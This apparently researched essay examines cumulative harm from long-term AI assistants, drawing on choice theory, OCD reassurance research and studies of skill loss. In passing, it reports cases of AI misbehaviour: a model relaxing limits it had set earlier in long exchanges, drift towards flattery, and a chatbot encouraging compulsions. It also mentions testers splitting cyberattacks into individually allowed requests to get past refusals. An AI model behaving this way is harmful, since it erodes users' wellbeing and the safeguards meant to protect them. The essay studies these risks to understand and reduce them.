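# Cumulative harm from many individually harmless requests to long-term AI assistants

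## Harmless requests and harmful patterns

Cumulative harm from AI assistants is harm that comes from a series of requests, none of which would be harmful alone. It became a practical subject once people began using one assistant for months at a time and assistants began to remember some of what users told them. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, show why the series matters by comparing a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one uninterrupted session with a user who does so ten times over ten weekly sessions. The amount of text is similar, but ten mentions in one session may reflect curiosity or an attempt to think a topic through, while mentions spread over ten weeks may indicate that the user is at higher risk.

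The two cases differ only in timing, and Mitchell and colleagues doubt that language models keep track of dates well. A model that judges elapsed time by the amount of text would treat both users alike. This doubt rests on studies of temporal reasoning from 2023 to 2025, so the weakness may well have shrunk since then. Ordinary software can also record the date of every session, but dates help only if the system can access the earlier sessions and compares them.

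### Long-term assistants and what they remember

A long-term assistant is an AI system that serves the same person over weeks or months and keeps some memory of earlier sessions. A companion is a long-term assistant that people use mainly for conversation, support or a relationship. A household agent acts in the home by placing orders, scheduling, sending reminders or controlling devices. One product can do both jobs. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% of whom had used AI assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation. People use the same general-purpose assistants for work and everyday tasks.

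Household agents are newer but already on sale. Amazon says its Alexa+ assistant can run smart-home devices, book appointments and order groceries from Amazon Fresh and Whole Foods Market. According to Fortune (2025), Amazon plans to make money from the service largely through sales of clothes, groceries and other consumer goods. Under that plan, a customer who orders more each month would count as a success.

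Such a system stores more than a list of facts but does not keep every detail. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a set of short notes, which the system wrote mostly when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember". OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, introduced in April 2025, that also draws on past chats and condenses them. The 2026 version builds on that process and is designed to serve hundreds of millions of users over several years. Depending on the settings, the memory can also include information from files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant does not search a user's history for every reply, only when earlier context is likely to improve the answer. The memory may therefore contain traces of a user's ten bad evenings, and the assistant may still answer on the eleventh without consulting them.

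OpenAI judges this memory by whether it carries useful facts forward, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date. These are sensible aims, but a system could meet all of them without holding any information about whether a user now asks for the same thing four times as often as in the spring.

### Why safety checks look at one reply or one conversation

Most safety testing relies on request-by-request assessment, which judges each request by its own content and likely effect, without considering the series it belongs to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a fair example. Anthropic's testers gave the model single harmful prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and measured the share of replies that gave no help with the harm. They also ran longer tests, in which another model played a user who tried to steer a conversation step by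 step towards something harmful, and graded each conversation as a whole. Neither test measures the effects on a user who comes back every evening for half a year.

Testers have good reasons to work this way. They can copy a dangerous answer, inspect it and grade it again later. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that a gradual loss of confidence, or a growing reliance on the assistant, may leave nothing comparable to examine. Causes are also hard to assign. If a user grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. Researchers also have to choose which outcome to measure, when to start and how long to follow users. Mitchell and colleagues add that private companies own most of the naturally occurring records of long-term use, and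 outside researchers cannot study them.

Finding no unacceptable reply in a sample does not show that a system is safe for sustained use. Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for the failure to consider the course of a person's requests and condition across many sessions. A 2024 paper by Iason Gabriel and colleagues made a broader version of this complaint. According to the summary in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026), the paper listed emotional and material dependence on assistants among the risks and described an "evaluation gap", in which tests concentrate on the model and leave out the people and institutions around it.

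Researchers have begun to measure how much a tester can miss by looking at only one message. Peart and colleagues worked with three experienced community mental health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Each scenario contained five cues, none of which was meant to amount to a crisis alone, but which together gave cause for concern. The researchers added the cues to the same everyday conversation of 21 user messages, about things like replying to a friend or cooking with what was in the cupboard. One version put all five cues in the last message, and the other spread them through the conversation. The support workers decided in advance what a good response would be, from gently suggesting support while finishing the task to pausing the task.

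Across more than 7,400 conversations, scattering the cues made a large difference. Four of the six models tested (Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) gave a good enough response in 26–59% of conversations when the cues appeared together, but in only 3–6% when they were scattered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did so in 68–97% of conversations with the cues together and 59–87% with them scattered. The spread between models suggests that the failure is not inherent in the technology, although even the best model fell short in 13% of the scattered conversations. The test was also easier than long-term use in one respect, because the model had the full text of the earlier conversation available. If a person made the same five remarks over five weeks, a good response would depend on the assistant's memory as well as its judgement.

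People who work to protect others face the same problem outside AI. According to an analysis of 645 serious case reviews in the UK, cited by Peart and colleagues, harm from neglect accumulates over years and professionals can easily play it down. In England and Wales, coercive control becomes a criminal offence when the behaviour is repeated or continuous, so a court has to consider the pattern. In six domestic homicide reviews, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had read the earlier risk assessments together.

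Checking every session would not be enough if nobody compared the results. *LongCounsel-8* (2026), a benchmark of 7,749 series of five counselling sessions each, starts from the observation that a method can score a client's depression accurately in every session and still fail to track how it changes. Errors of a point or two look small in any one session, but they can hide a slow rise or create the appearance of one.

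Some developers have begun to look across conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier conversations that ChatGPT uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests with several conversations, safe-response performance on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so readers cannot tell from these figures how often the model still fails. More importantly, OpenAI deliberately limits the notes' scope. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not slow changes in how a person eats, spends, sleeps or seeks comfort, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

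### What counts as cumulative harm

Li and colleagues use a related term, "accumulative AI risk", for risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of a person's interactions with an AI system. This definition is useful because it covers more than the number of interactions. The same advice can have more effect once a user trusts its source, and a later reply can repair an earlier mistake. The subject is difficult because, when harm comes from gradual exposure, there may be no single output that a reviewer could mark as wrong, as Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affective AI Safety*, their paper on harms to people's emotional lives.

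That feature distinguishes cumulative harm from several similar problems. Someone who asks for a dangerous dose of a medicine has made one harmful request, and a check on that request can catch it. Someone who splits a malicious task into innocent-looking pieces knows the goal and hides it, as outside testers did when they divided cyberattacks into requests that Anthropic would allow individually. Cumulative harm can happen without anyone hiding anything. The person at risk is the user, who may be no more aware of the pattern than the assistant is.

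Cumulative harm also differs from the problem of a model whose behaviour gets worse as a conversation goes on. Anthropic's reviewers saw this happen with Claude Mythos 5.1, which sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a long exchange. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes a related fault, in which an agent's conduct becomes less safe as its stored memory grows. Both are faults in the system's own behaviour, and a careful reader could in principle find the bad reply or action. Cumulative harm can occur even when the two-hundredth reply is as good as the first. The same person can experience both problems, since a model that drifts towards flattery over a long conversation may also do slow damage over a year, but fixing the drift would not by itself prevent the damage.

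### Ana, Ben and Carl

Three invented users show how such patterns develop. Every night before she goes to sleep, Ana asks her AI companion whether her partner still loves her. She describes something from the day, such as a short text message or a distracted dinner, and the companion replies that tiredness is a more likely explanation than lost love. The answer is kind and quite possibly true, and most friends would give it. Li and colleagues sketch a similar case, in which a user asks again and again whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress and offers a plausible interpretation, but over many sessions the user may find it harder to consider other interpretations. They present this case as an illustration of a risk and do not claim that assistants generally have this effect.

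Ben has a household agent order food and drink late at night, and he does it more often each month. Every order is legal, he can afford it, and he confirms it himself. When a customer orders a takeaway through Alexa+, for instance, Amazon shows the items, quantities, prices and total cost before the purchase goes through. This is a good safeguard against a wrong order or an unexpected bill, but it covers only the current order, and Ben might be troubled by the increase since last winter.

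Carl is 79 and uses an agent that his family set up. He first lets it take over the shopping, because the bags are heavy. Later he hands it his telephone calls, because he dislikes recorded menus, and then his appointments. Each is reasonable to give up, but the walk to the shop may have been most of his exercise, and the calls may have been a good part of his conversation. A detector that simply counts repeated requests would pick out Ana, who repeats a request, and Ben, who repeats one faster, but it would miss Carl, who asks for each new thing once. The agent has no record of what he no longer does, which is where the change has occurred.

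All three stories also have an innocent reading. Ana may be having a hard month while her partner works abroad. She sleeps badly, and the questions stop when he comes home. Ben may have changed shifts, so he now eats dinner at midnight and the extra orders replace meals he used to buy at work. Carl may be relieved by the handover, because he never liked shopping and now spends the saved hours with his grandchildren.

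The requests could be word for word the same under either reading. An assistant may not know the facts that would tell the readings apart, such as a work rota, a partner's travel dates, or how an old man spends his afternoons. A long record helps, but Mitchell and colleagues note that people's goals and the circumstances in which they write also change over months. A pattern is therefore not in itself a harm. Li and colleagues, who worry about the risk, insist on this point, noting that advice is often meant to change people, repetition can strengthen learning, and company may make a lonely person feel less lonely. Anyone who alleges harm has to say which outcome is bad and show how use of the assistant affects it.

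Suppose the worse reading is true of all three. Ana, Ben and Carl made each request for a reason that seemed good at the time, so how did they end up worse off? Could the assistant have seen it coming, and how many people with a new shift pattern would it have to suspect to find one person like Ben? If it did see a trend, should it say anything to an adult who had asked only for help with supper? And if it should, how and when should it speak so that Ana hears concern rather than another reason to doubt?

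## How a series of reasonable choices adds up to a loss

For decades, mostly without considering AI, philosophers and economists have studied how a person can choose sensibly every time and still lose overall. They disagree about which choice is the mistake, and some think none is.

### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes it, the device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1000. Once a week, the man can try all the settings and compare them, then return to his current setting and decide whether to move up by one. Each time he moves up, he gets $10,000 but can never permanently return to a lower setting. The increase in current is so small that he can't feel the difference between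 one setting and the next.

In the first week the choice looks easy, since he gains $10,000 and feels nothing. The same reasoning leads to the same choice in week 2, week 300 and week 700. But settings far apart do feel different, and the highest one is agony. White (2017) describes the man as willing by then to give back all $10,000,000 to have the device turned off.

His preferences are circular. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1000, but he also prefers 0 to 1000. The standard theory of rational choice counts him as irrational because it requires preferences to be transitive, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The case is a puzzle because he wants only what most people want, which is more money and less pain. Quinn thought that most of us resemble him. Ben's suppers would fit among Quinn's examples, which Futility Closet's *The Puzzle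 of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes: one more bite of food, one more puff of a cigarette, one more idle moment.

### Was one of the steps a mistake?

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that the story cannot be true as told. If the man feels no discomfort at setting 0, and every setting feels exactly like the one before, then he feels no discomfort at 1000. Since he is in agony at 1000, some steps must change how he feels, even if he cannot pick them out. They compare him to a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. However slowly the voltage rises, at some point the display jumps from 0 to 1. A step may also change only his chance of feeling discomfort. In their example, a person at setting 10 has an 18% chance of feeling slight discomfort at a given moment and otherwise feels none. At setting 11, the chance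 is 19%.

They also have an explanation for why people keep moving up to the next setting. When two options look alike in one respect, people tend to ignore that respect and decide on the other. Adjacent settings look alike in pain but differ in money, so people decide on money every time and consider pain only when they compare the last setting with the first. Ben may well reason the same way, deciding on the food because one more order hardly changes his weight or his bank balance.

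One reply is that some steps do real damage. The change from 0 to 1000 is the sum of a thousand small changes, so if the sum is a loss, at least one of the small changes must be a loss too. Budolfson (2024) develops this reply in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*. The first $10,000 makes a large difference to a person's life and later payments make less, while each unit of pain may be about as bad as the last. If so, there is a best setting, and every step beyond it adds pain that outweighs the extra money. Economists reason in the same way about the best level of pollution. But Budolfson concedes that the man could not identify this setting in advance, because he has never lived with that much pain or money, and would not recognise it when he reached it. Budolfson advises continuing until you can tell that you have passed the best setting, and then stopping.

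Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, argue that no single step has to be a mistake. They imagine Barry, who has mild chronic back pain and is offered $100,000, once only, for an injection that will worsen the pain by too little for him to notice. It would be strange to call Barry irrational for accepting, however much his back already hurts. Yet the self-torturer must at some point refuse exactly this exchange. Tenenbaum and Raffman attribute the difference to the self-torturer's choice being part of a series.

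They explain it through what they call vague projects, which have no definite moment of completion. Someone writing a book has to spend many hours on it, but no particular hour is necessary. On many afternoons she would rather read one more newspaper article, and reading one more would not stop her from finishing the book, but if she gave in every time, she would never finish it. Living a life reasonably free of pain has the same structure, and so, one might add, does staying in decent health. A person with such a project has to act for it often enough. On any given occasion she may pass up a pleasure for its sake, but she seldom has to. A pattern of actions can therefore be irrational even when no single action in it is.

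Critics doubt that vagueness explains how reasonable choices add up to a loss. *Do we have Vague Projects? (2016)* argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, so a little less pain is always a little better. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, contends that Tenenbaum and Raffman's argument fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer. Elson worries partly that it may only restate the paradox of the heap, in which no single grain turns a few grains into a heap. The critics seem right about Ben's money, since every pound he spends leaves him with a pound less. Tenenbaum and Raffman have a better case where harm comes by chance. If each cigarette carries the same small, independent risk of cancer and gives the same pleasure, every choice is identical, and a search for the best stopping point ends in smoking always or never.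 Yet a person who smokes a few and then quits seems sensible.

An agent that handles Ben's orders one by one can't identify a bad order on either account. If Budolfson is right, some of the orders were losses, but nobody could have said which, while if Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, none of them was a mistake. Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe a self-torturer with amnesia, who forgets the earlier steps, attributes his pain to an accidental injury and has no reason to expect further offers. He ends in the same agony, but it is hard to blame him for any of his choices. An agent that assesses each request separately is in the same position, even when its memory holds the whole series.

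### One order or two hundred

In *Choice Bracketing*, Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999) gave economists names for these views. A person who brackets narrowly judges each choice on its own, while a person who brackets broadly considers the consequences of many choices together. Ben might sincerely want a late supper tonight but not want 200 late suppers this year, with all their consequences.

Most people seem to bracket narrowly even when the stakes are clear. In *Revealing choice bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) ran three kinds of experiment, in which people divided money between risky investments, divided it between other people, or shopped for goods to which the researchers had assigned values. Narrow bracketing fitted the choices of 40–43% of subjects and broad bracketing those of 0–16%. Many subjects fitted neither model exactly. After adjusting for how precisely each model predicts,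 they classified about 74% as narrow bracketers and about 13% as broad ones, the latter figure coming from Freeman's account for Simon Fraser University (2024). Ben's position is probably harder than these laboratory tasks, because his choices are spread over a year and he has to remember the earlier ones.

Read and colleagues argue that broad bracketing generally leads to better results because it lets people take all the consequences into account, but that narrower bracketing is sometimes superior. Someone with a year of tedious physiotherapy ahead may do better to consider only today's ten minutes. A yearly total can discourage people from good things as well as bad ones, so an assistant that shows Ben his total gives him more information but may not improve his decision.

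### Why tonight looks different from next Thursday

Present bias, unlike bracketing, can explain why Ben might turn down a single order if he had to place it a week ahead. In the standard economic model, which Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) review, one discount rate represents all the reasons people care less about later effects. If that rate is constant, an extra week's delay shrinks the pleasure of a supper and its downsides in the same proportion, so it never changes whether the supper seems worth ordering. Real preferences do reverse with delay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who always plans to save for her retirement but, whenever the chance to save comes close, prefers one more small indulgence first.

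The simplest model of present bias leaves immediate effects alone and multiplies all later ones by a single factor, β (beta), which is below 1:

value now = immediate effects + β × (sum of all later effects)

Suppose that a late order is worth 10 to Ben while he eats it and costs him 12 later, in poor sleep, weight and money. The units are arbitrary. If his β is 0.7, the same order looks like this from three positions:

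| How Ben judges the order | Pleasure | Later cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight, about to order | 10 | 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 | +1.6 |
| A week ahead | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 | −1.4 |
| With no present bias (β = 1) | 10 | 12 | −2 |

Each evening, ordering looks to him like a gain of 1.6 but is actually a loss of 2, so 200 orders lose him 400. A week ahead, he would rather not order, because the pleasure and the cost are then both in the future and β shrinks them equally. When the evening comes, he would order at any β below 10/12, or about 0.83, not just at 0.7.

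An assistant that mentions the pattern while Ben is ordering has to argue against the +1.6. On a Sunday afternoon, when he is looking ahead to the coming week, he already thinks the orders are a bad idea and can act on that view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a workplace savings scheme that starts in a month and requires a month's notice to leave, so someone who suddenly wants to spend the money can't get out in time. Ben could tell his agent to take food orders only before eight in the evening, and to wait a day before lifting that rule. Without the delay, he could cancel the rule whenever he wanted to order at midnight.

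The wording of the question matters as well as the hour. If Ben thinks of tonight's order as settling all 200 evenings, tonight counts as +1.6 and each of the other 199 as −1.4. The total is −277 even by his own biased reckoning, so he should refuse the series. He would most like to order tonight and stop tomorrow, which comes to +1.6, but tomorrow he will like the same plan again. So Ben may answer sensibly even at midnight if he is asked about the whole year, though he will want the change to begin the next day.

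Unlike Ben, the self-torturer would accept one more step as readily on a Sunday afternoon as on any other day, because his preferences do not shift as the choice approaches. Deciding at a calmer time would not help him unless he also considered the whole series of steps. If Ben's problem turns out to be like the self-torturer's, an assistant gains little by waiting until Sunday to ask him about a single order.

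### Steady addition, habit and threshold

In Ben's sum each order adds the same loss, which is the simplest way for a loss to build up. An agent that knew all the later losses could object to the first order, though few people would welcome an objection over a loss of 2. In practice it would know them less precisely. If its estimate for a single order may be wrong by 3 in either direction, it cannot tell a loss of 2 from a gain of 1. A running total makes the loss easier to see, as long as the errors are not all in the same direction.

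Risk can also add up steadily while the harm arrives all at once, as with the cigarettes. A one-in-a-thousand chance of serious harm, repeated independently 200 times, comes to about an 18% chance overall. More than four in five people who ran that risk would see no harm, so an agent can learn little from a clean record about whether the requests were safe.

Habit works differently, because each use raises the pull of the next. Suppose an ordinary evening's takeaway is at first worth 8 to Ben. With β at 0.7 the cost feels like 8.4, so he orders only after a hard day, when the food is worth 10. If those orders slowly raise the pull on ordinary evenings from 8 to 8.5, he begins to order every night. He then loses 3.5 on each ordinary order, even if all of the extra pull is real pleasure. The early orders did more damage than the 2 he lost on each, because they changed what he wanted later.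 An agent that treats each request as evidence of what Ben wants will miss its own part in making him want it. The later requests will also look better founded than the early ones, since he now wants the food more.

In the third shape, no harm occurs until the total crosses a limit. Ben's bank may charge him nothing until his account is empty, or Carl may lose strength for months without noticing and then find that he cannot climb the stairs. The request that crosses the limit is no worse than those before it, and an agent that looks for past harm will find none until then. Suppose that the limit is equally likely to lie at any of the next 200 orders and that crossing it costs 400. The first order carries an expected cost of 2. After 100 orders without harm, only 100 places remain where the limit could be, so the next order carries an expected cost of 4, twice that of the first.

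Budolfson's advice to continue until you can tell that you have gone too far works well when losses add up steadily. If Ben overshoots by ten orders, he loses 20 and stops. If he is forming a habit, he may notice the problem only when stopping has become harder. If the harm comes only past a threshold, he may notice nothing until it happens. So an agent that waits for clear evidence takes a larger risk in the last two cases, and it may not know which of the three it is in.

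### Does the calmer preference have authority?

This arithmetic treats −2 as the true value of an order. That figure comes from setting β to 1, which favors how Ben will judge tonight's order next Thursday over how he judges it now. A good argument for this choice is that Ben gives extra weight only to the current evening, so even at his most impatient he agrees with the calmer view about every other evening. He also plans not to order and regrets it when he does, which people do not usually do with choices they stand behind.

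But people may knowingly accept a long-run loss for present pleasure. A man who has seen the yearly total and still says the suppers are worth it has not miscalculated. Ben may also underrate a hot meal after a late shift when he considers it on Sunday afternoon, rested and fed. If that meal is really worth 13 to him, each order gains him 1 and the 200 orders gain him 200.

His order history may not settle the matter. In the theory of "rational addiction", smokers foresee how their habit will grow and choose it consistently. The economists Gruber and Koszegi changed one assumption, letting preferences shift over time. Their model still yielded the predictions about forward-looking behaviour that researchers had tested, but its best tax was at least a dollar a pack higher because it also counted the harm smokers do to themselves. If two models can share these predictions and still differ this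 much on welfare, a household agent should not expect to infer Ben's welfare from a list of his orders.

Regret is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people seem to give past satisfaction less weight than future satisfaction. On the morning after the meal, the pleasure is over and most of the bad effects are still to come, so almost any indulgence will look like a mistake. Ben can weigh the two more fairly before the meal, when both are still ahead.

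Ben's calmer preference has the most authority when he forms it in advance, returns to it several times, knows the total and remembers what the late shifts are like. Even then, it may not settle how many suppers are too many. Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that when two of a person's projects conflict, reasoning about means shows only that one has to give way, and the person still has to choose which. Ben may decide on two late suppers a week or keep them all, and an assistant that overrode his choice would need a defence of paternalism, which the figure of −2 does not provide.

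## How reassurance and convenience can weaken the person helped

The sums in Ben's case covered each order's effect on his sleep, weight and money. They left out another kind of loss, in which help leaves a person less able to do things, or bear them, without it. Clinicians who treat anxiety and researchers who study learning describe this loss in similar terms. Help brings relief, which makes the person more likely to ask again, and each time they ask they miss a chance to manage alone. The result can be dependence, meaning reliance that persists even though it harms abilities, relationships or wellbeing the person values.

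### Why reassurance has to be repeated

A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) has recurring distressing thoughts, such as a fear of having left the front door unlocked, and performs repeated acts to relieve the distress. One such act is asking someone else for reassurance. If a husband replies that he locked the door himself, the person feels relief within seconds. People tend to repeat whatever made an unpleasant feeling stop, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. The person then feels a stronger urge to ask when the next doubt comes, and gets worse at tolerating doubt because they never learn that the distress would have faded without an answer.

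In exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment for OCD, the patient deliberately faces the trigger, holds back from the usual ritual and compares what happens with what they feared. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, argue that anything that ends the uncertainty too early may weaken this learning. A true answer can end it too early as easily as a false one.

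Clinicians call help "accommodation" when it immediately relieves a person's distress but prolongs the underlying problem. *Supportive parenting can reduce child's anxiety* (2019), a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, gives the example of a parent who sleeps beside a child with separation anxiety. In *Social Support and Symptom Severity Among Patients With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a systematic review, 16 of 17 studies found that OCD was more severe in patients whose relatives accommodated them more. But patients in greater distress also ask for more accommodation, so these studies don't show whether the accommodation or the severe symptoms came first.

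### A treatment for the parents alone

Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020), in *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, compared treating anxious children directly with treating only the parents who help them. They randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders to two groups. Sixty children had cognitive behavioural therapy, the standard treatment, which teaches ways of coping with worry. For the other 64, a therapist saw only the parents, in a programme called SPACE (Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions). Both treatments took an hour a week for twelve weeks.

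*Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes a programme in which parents practise replies that acknowledge the child's fear and express confidence that the child can cope with it, rather than simply refusing. They then choose one accommodation to reduce, announce the plan to the child in a letter and stick to it. Once that has worked, they choose another.

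SPACE did as well as CBT, within a margin that Lebowitz and colleagues had chosen on statistical and clinical grounds. Evaluators who did not know which treatment a child had received judged that 87.5% of the SPACE group and 75.5% of the CBT group had improved significantly, according to the press release on Newswise. Accommodation fell in both groups, but more after SPACE.

So a change in how parents respond can help a child whom no therapist has met. The trial does not isolate the effect of giving less reassurance, because the parents also learned the supportive replies. It also had no untreated group, so nobody can say how many of the children would have improved anyway. A child's improvement probably changes how parents respond, too. Accommodation also fell in the CBT families, whose parents had no treatment, most likely because calmer children asked for less.

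Accommodation occurs with adults like Ana as well as with children. *How family accommodation impacts anxiety and OCD treatment across the lifespan* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study that found it in every age group. When intensive treatment directly addressed the family's habits, the amount of accommodation at the start did not predict how much the patient improved.

### Reassurance without a limit

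Relatives get tired of answering the same question, friends push back, and therapists set boundaries. Zaboski and colleagues think these ordinary limits do patients some good. They argue that reassurance interferes most with recovery when it comes fast, leaves little doubt, fits the particular fear, takes little effort to get and never runs out. A chatbot's reassurance can have all of these properties, and a user can rephrase the question until the reply feels right. Their argument is based on the similarity between chatbots and accommodating relatives, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether reassurance from a chatbot weakens the learning that treatment depends on.

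There is some evidence that people with OCD use chatbots in this way. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD, 31 of which described compulsions that involved AI. People asked a chatbot for reassurance, confessed to it or had it make decisions for them. One person suspected that friends thought the OCD had improved because the questions were now going to ChatGPT instead. Family and friends may therefore fail to notice a problem. Barkhuff coded the posts alone, and people who seek help on such a forum are unlikely to be typical users, so the study does not show how common this is. The chatbots' responses also varied, with one person complaining that ChatGPT had stopped answering reassurance questions and another saying it had encouraged the compulsions.

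*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a patient, called Hailey, who is a closer parallel to Ana. She is in her mid-20s and has generalised anxiety disorder and depression, both fairly well controlled. In the summer of 2024 her manager suggested using ChatGPT for emails to customers. Over the next two years she came to use it for about 90% of her professional emails, and then to write texts to a boyfriend, guess what his messages meant and predict whether a graduate school would accept her. She consulted ChatGPT several times a day when her life was uncertain, but could go for days without it when her life was calm.

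Hailey knew that chatbots tend to flatter, so she told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers. Then she asked whether it was just saying that. If her experience is typical, making an assistant more candid will not stop people seeking reassurance, because a candid answer can also reassure. She felt more confident while using ChatGPT, but over time she became less confident in her own judgement. When her therapist asked whether she had lost competence or confidence, she decided she had mostly lost confidence. This is one patient's account, without standard measures, and Armstrong does not claim that ChatGPT caused the change.

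Some evidence is less worrying. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with various psychiatric vulnerabilities in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. A second model scored the replies for concerning behaviour. Scores were lowest for simulated users with OCD and for those who wanted reassurance, and newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer, except for Grok. But each test was a single conversation of at most ten exchanges, and scores rose as the conversations went on, though only gradually for OCD.

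### Ana's question at bedtime

Ana asks the assistant whether her partner still loves her, and the reply calms her enough to sleep. If she has fallen into a habit of seeking reassurance, feeling calmer makes her more likely to ask again, and she gets less practice at falling asleep without knowing. She may also ask her partner less often, though only her partner could answer the question. A more convincing argument that her partner is just tired would not prevent these effects.

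A reply based on SPACE would instead take Ana's worry seriously and express confidence that she can leave it until morning. Zaboski and colleagues propose similar steps for patients who use chatbots, who would first limit themselves to one question, then avoid rephrasing it, and then make small decisions without consulting the chatbot. They stress that nobody has evaluated these steps. They also expect patients who are blocked from asking a question to ask it elsewhere, in a search engine, a forum or a conversation with a relative. Ana has no diagnosis, so evidence from children with anxiety disorders applies to her only by analogy.

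Reassurance is sometimes appropriate. If Ana's partner has just come out of hospital after an accident, a few weeks of nightly comfort may help her through, and her questions will probably stop when the danger has passed. Or she may already be in therapy and use the companion at eleven at night, when the urge to seek reassurance is strongest, to rehearse how she will wait. Zaboski and colleagues accept that an environment that never answers is not ideal either.

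They suggest asking how a person knew when to stop. Somebody using help as a scaffold stops when the task is finished, whereas somebody seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right. The same person can do both. A therapist writing in Sheppard Pratt's *ChatOCD* had used AI as a tool to compare pillows, and also compulsively, to track a child's sleep and seek reassurance about it. These requests would be difficult to sort by topic or tone, but only the pillow comparison has a clear end, when a pillow is chosen.

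### Practice that never takes place

People can lose skills without being anxious. Asking for an answer saves a person effort, which makes asking more attractive the next time. They then get less practice and may later have less skill.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to the news site PsyPost. Some practised without technology, some with ChatGPT, and some with a tutor version that gave hints but withheld the answer. The broadcaster KQED reports that students with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those who practised without technology, but then scored 17% worse on a test without it. It reports that students with the tutor solved 127% more practice problems and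 did about as well on the test as those who had used no AI.

The guarded tutor thus prevented the harm, but despite that success in practice, it produced no measurable gain in learning. Students who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. If an assistant had asked them whether it was helping, they would have wrongly said yes.

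Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among adults at work. They gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and let half of them use an assistant based on GPT-4o. The group with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterward. They were not significantly faster, although all of them finished the second task and four of the 26 without AI did not. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned this skill.

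Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings. Four developers only asked the assistant for code and pasted it in, and they averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others did almost the same but then asked about the code, and they averaged 86%. Another four began with a question or two but had handed over all the writing by the second task, and they averaged 35%. These groups are far too small for firm conclusions, but they suggest that people can ask for finished work and still learn if they then make the effort to understand it. A household agent offers less opportunity for that. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss from agents than from chat assistants, because with an agent people no longer need to work out what to ask.

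People may also stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, the rules for excluding weak participants may have kept more of them in the AI group, so the second is better evidence. In the second, 585 people worked on fractions, about half of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar that could supply the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant and gave everyone the same three problems. The AI group solved 71% and the others 77%. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could have been due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved fewer problems (76% against 89%) and skipped more (8% against 1%).

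In the fractions experiment, the results differed with how people said they had used the assistant:

| Use of the AI during practice | People | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all, though available | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the results don't establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful. Those who ignored it did better than people who never had it, perhaps because the more diligent left it alone. All four groups had done about equally well on a pretest, but its three easy problems may not reveal much about diligence.

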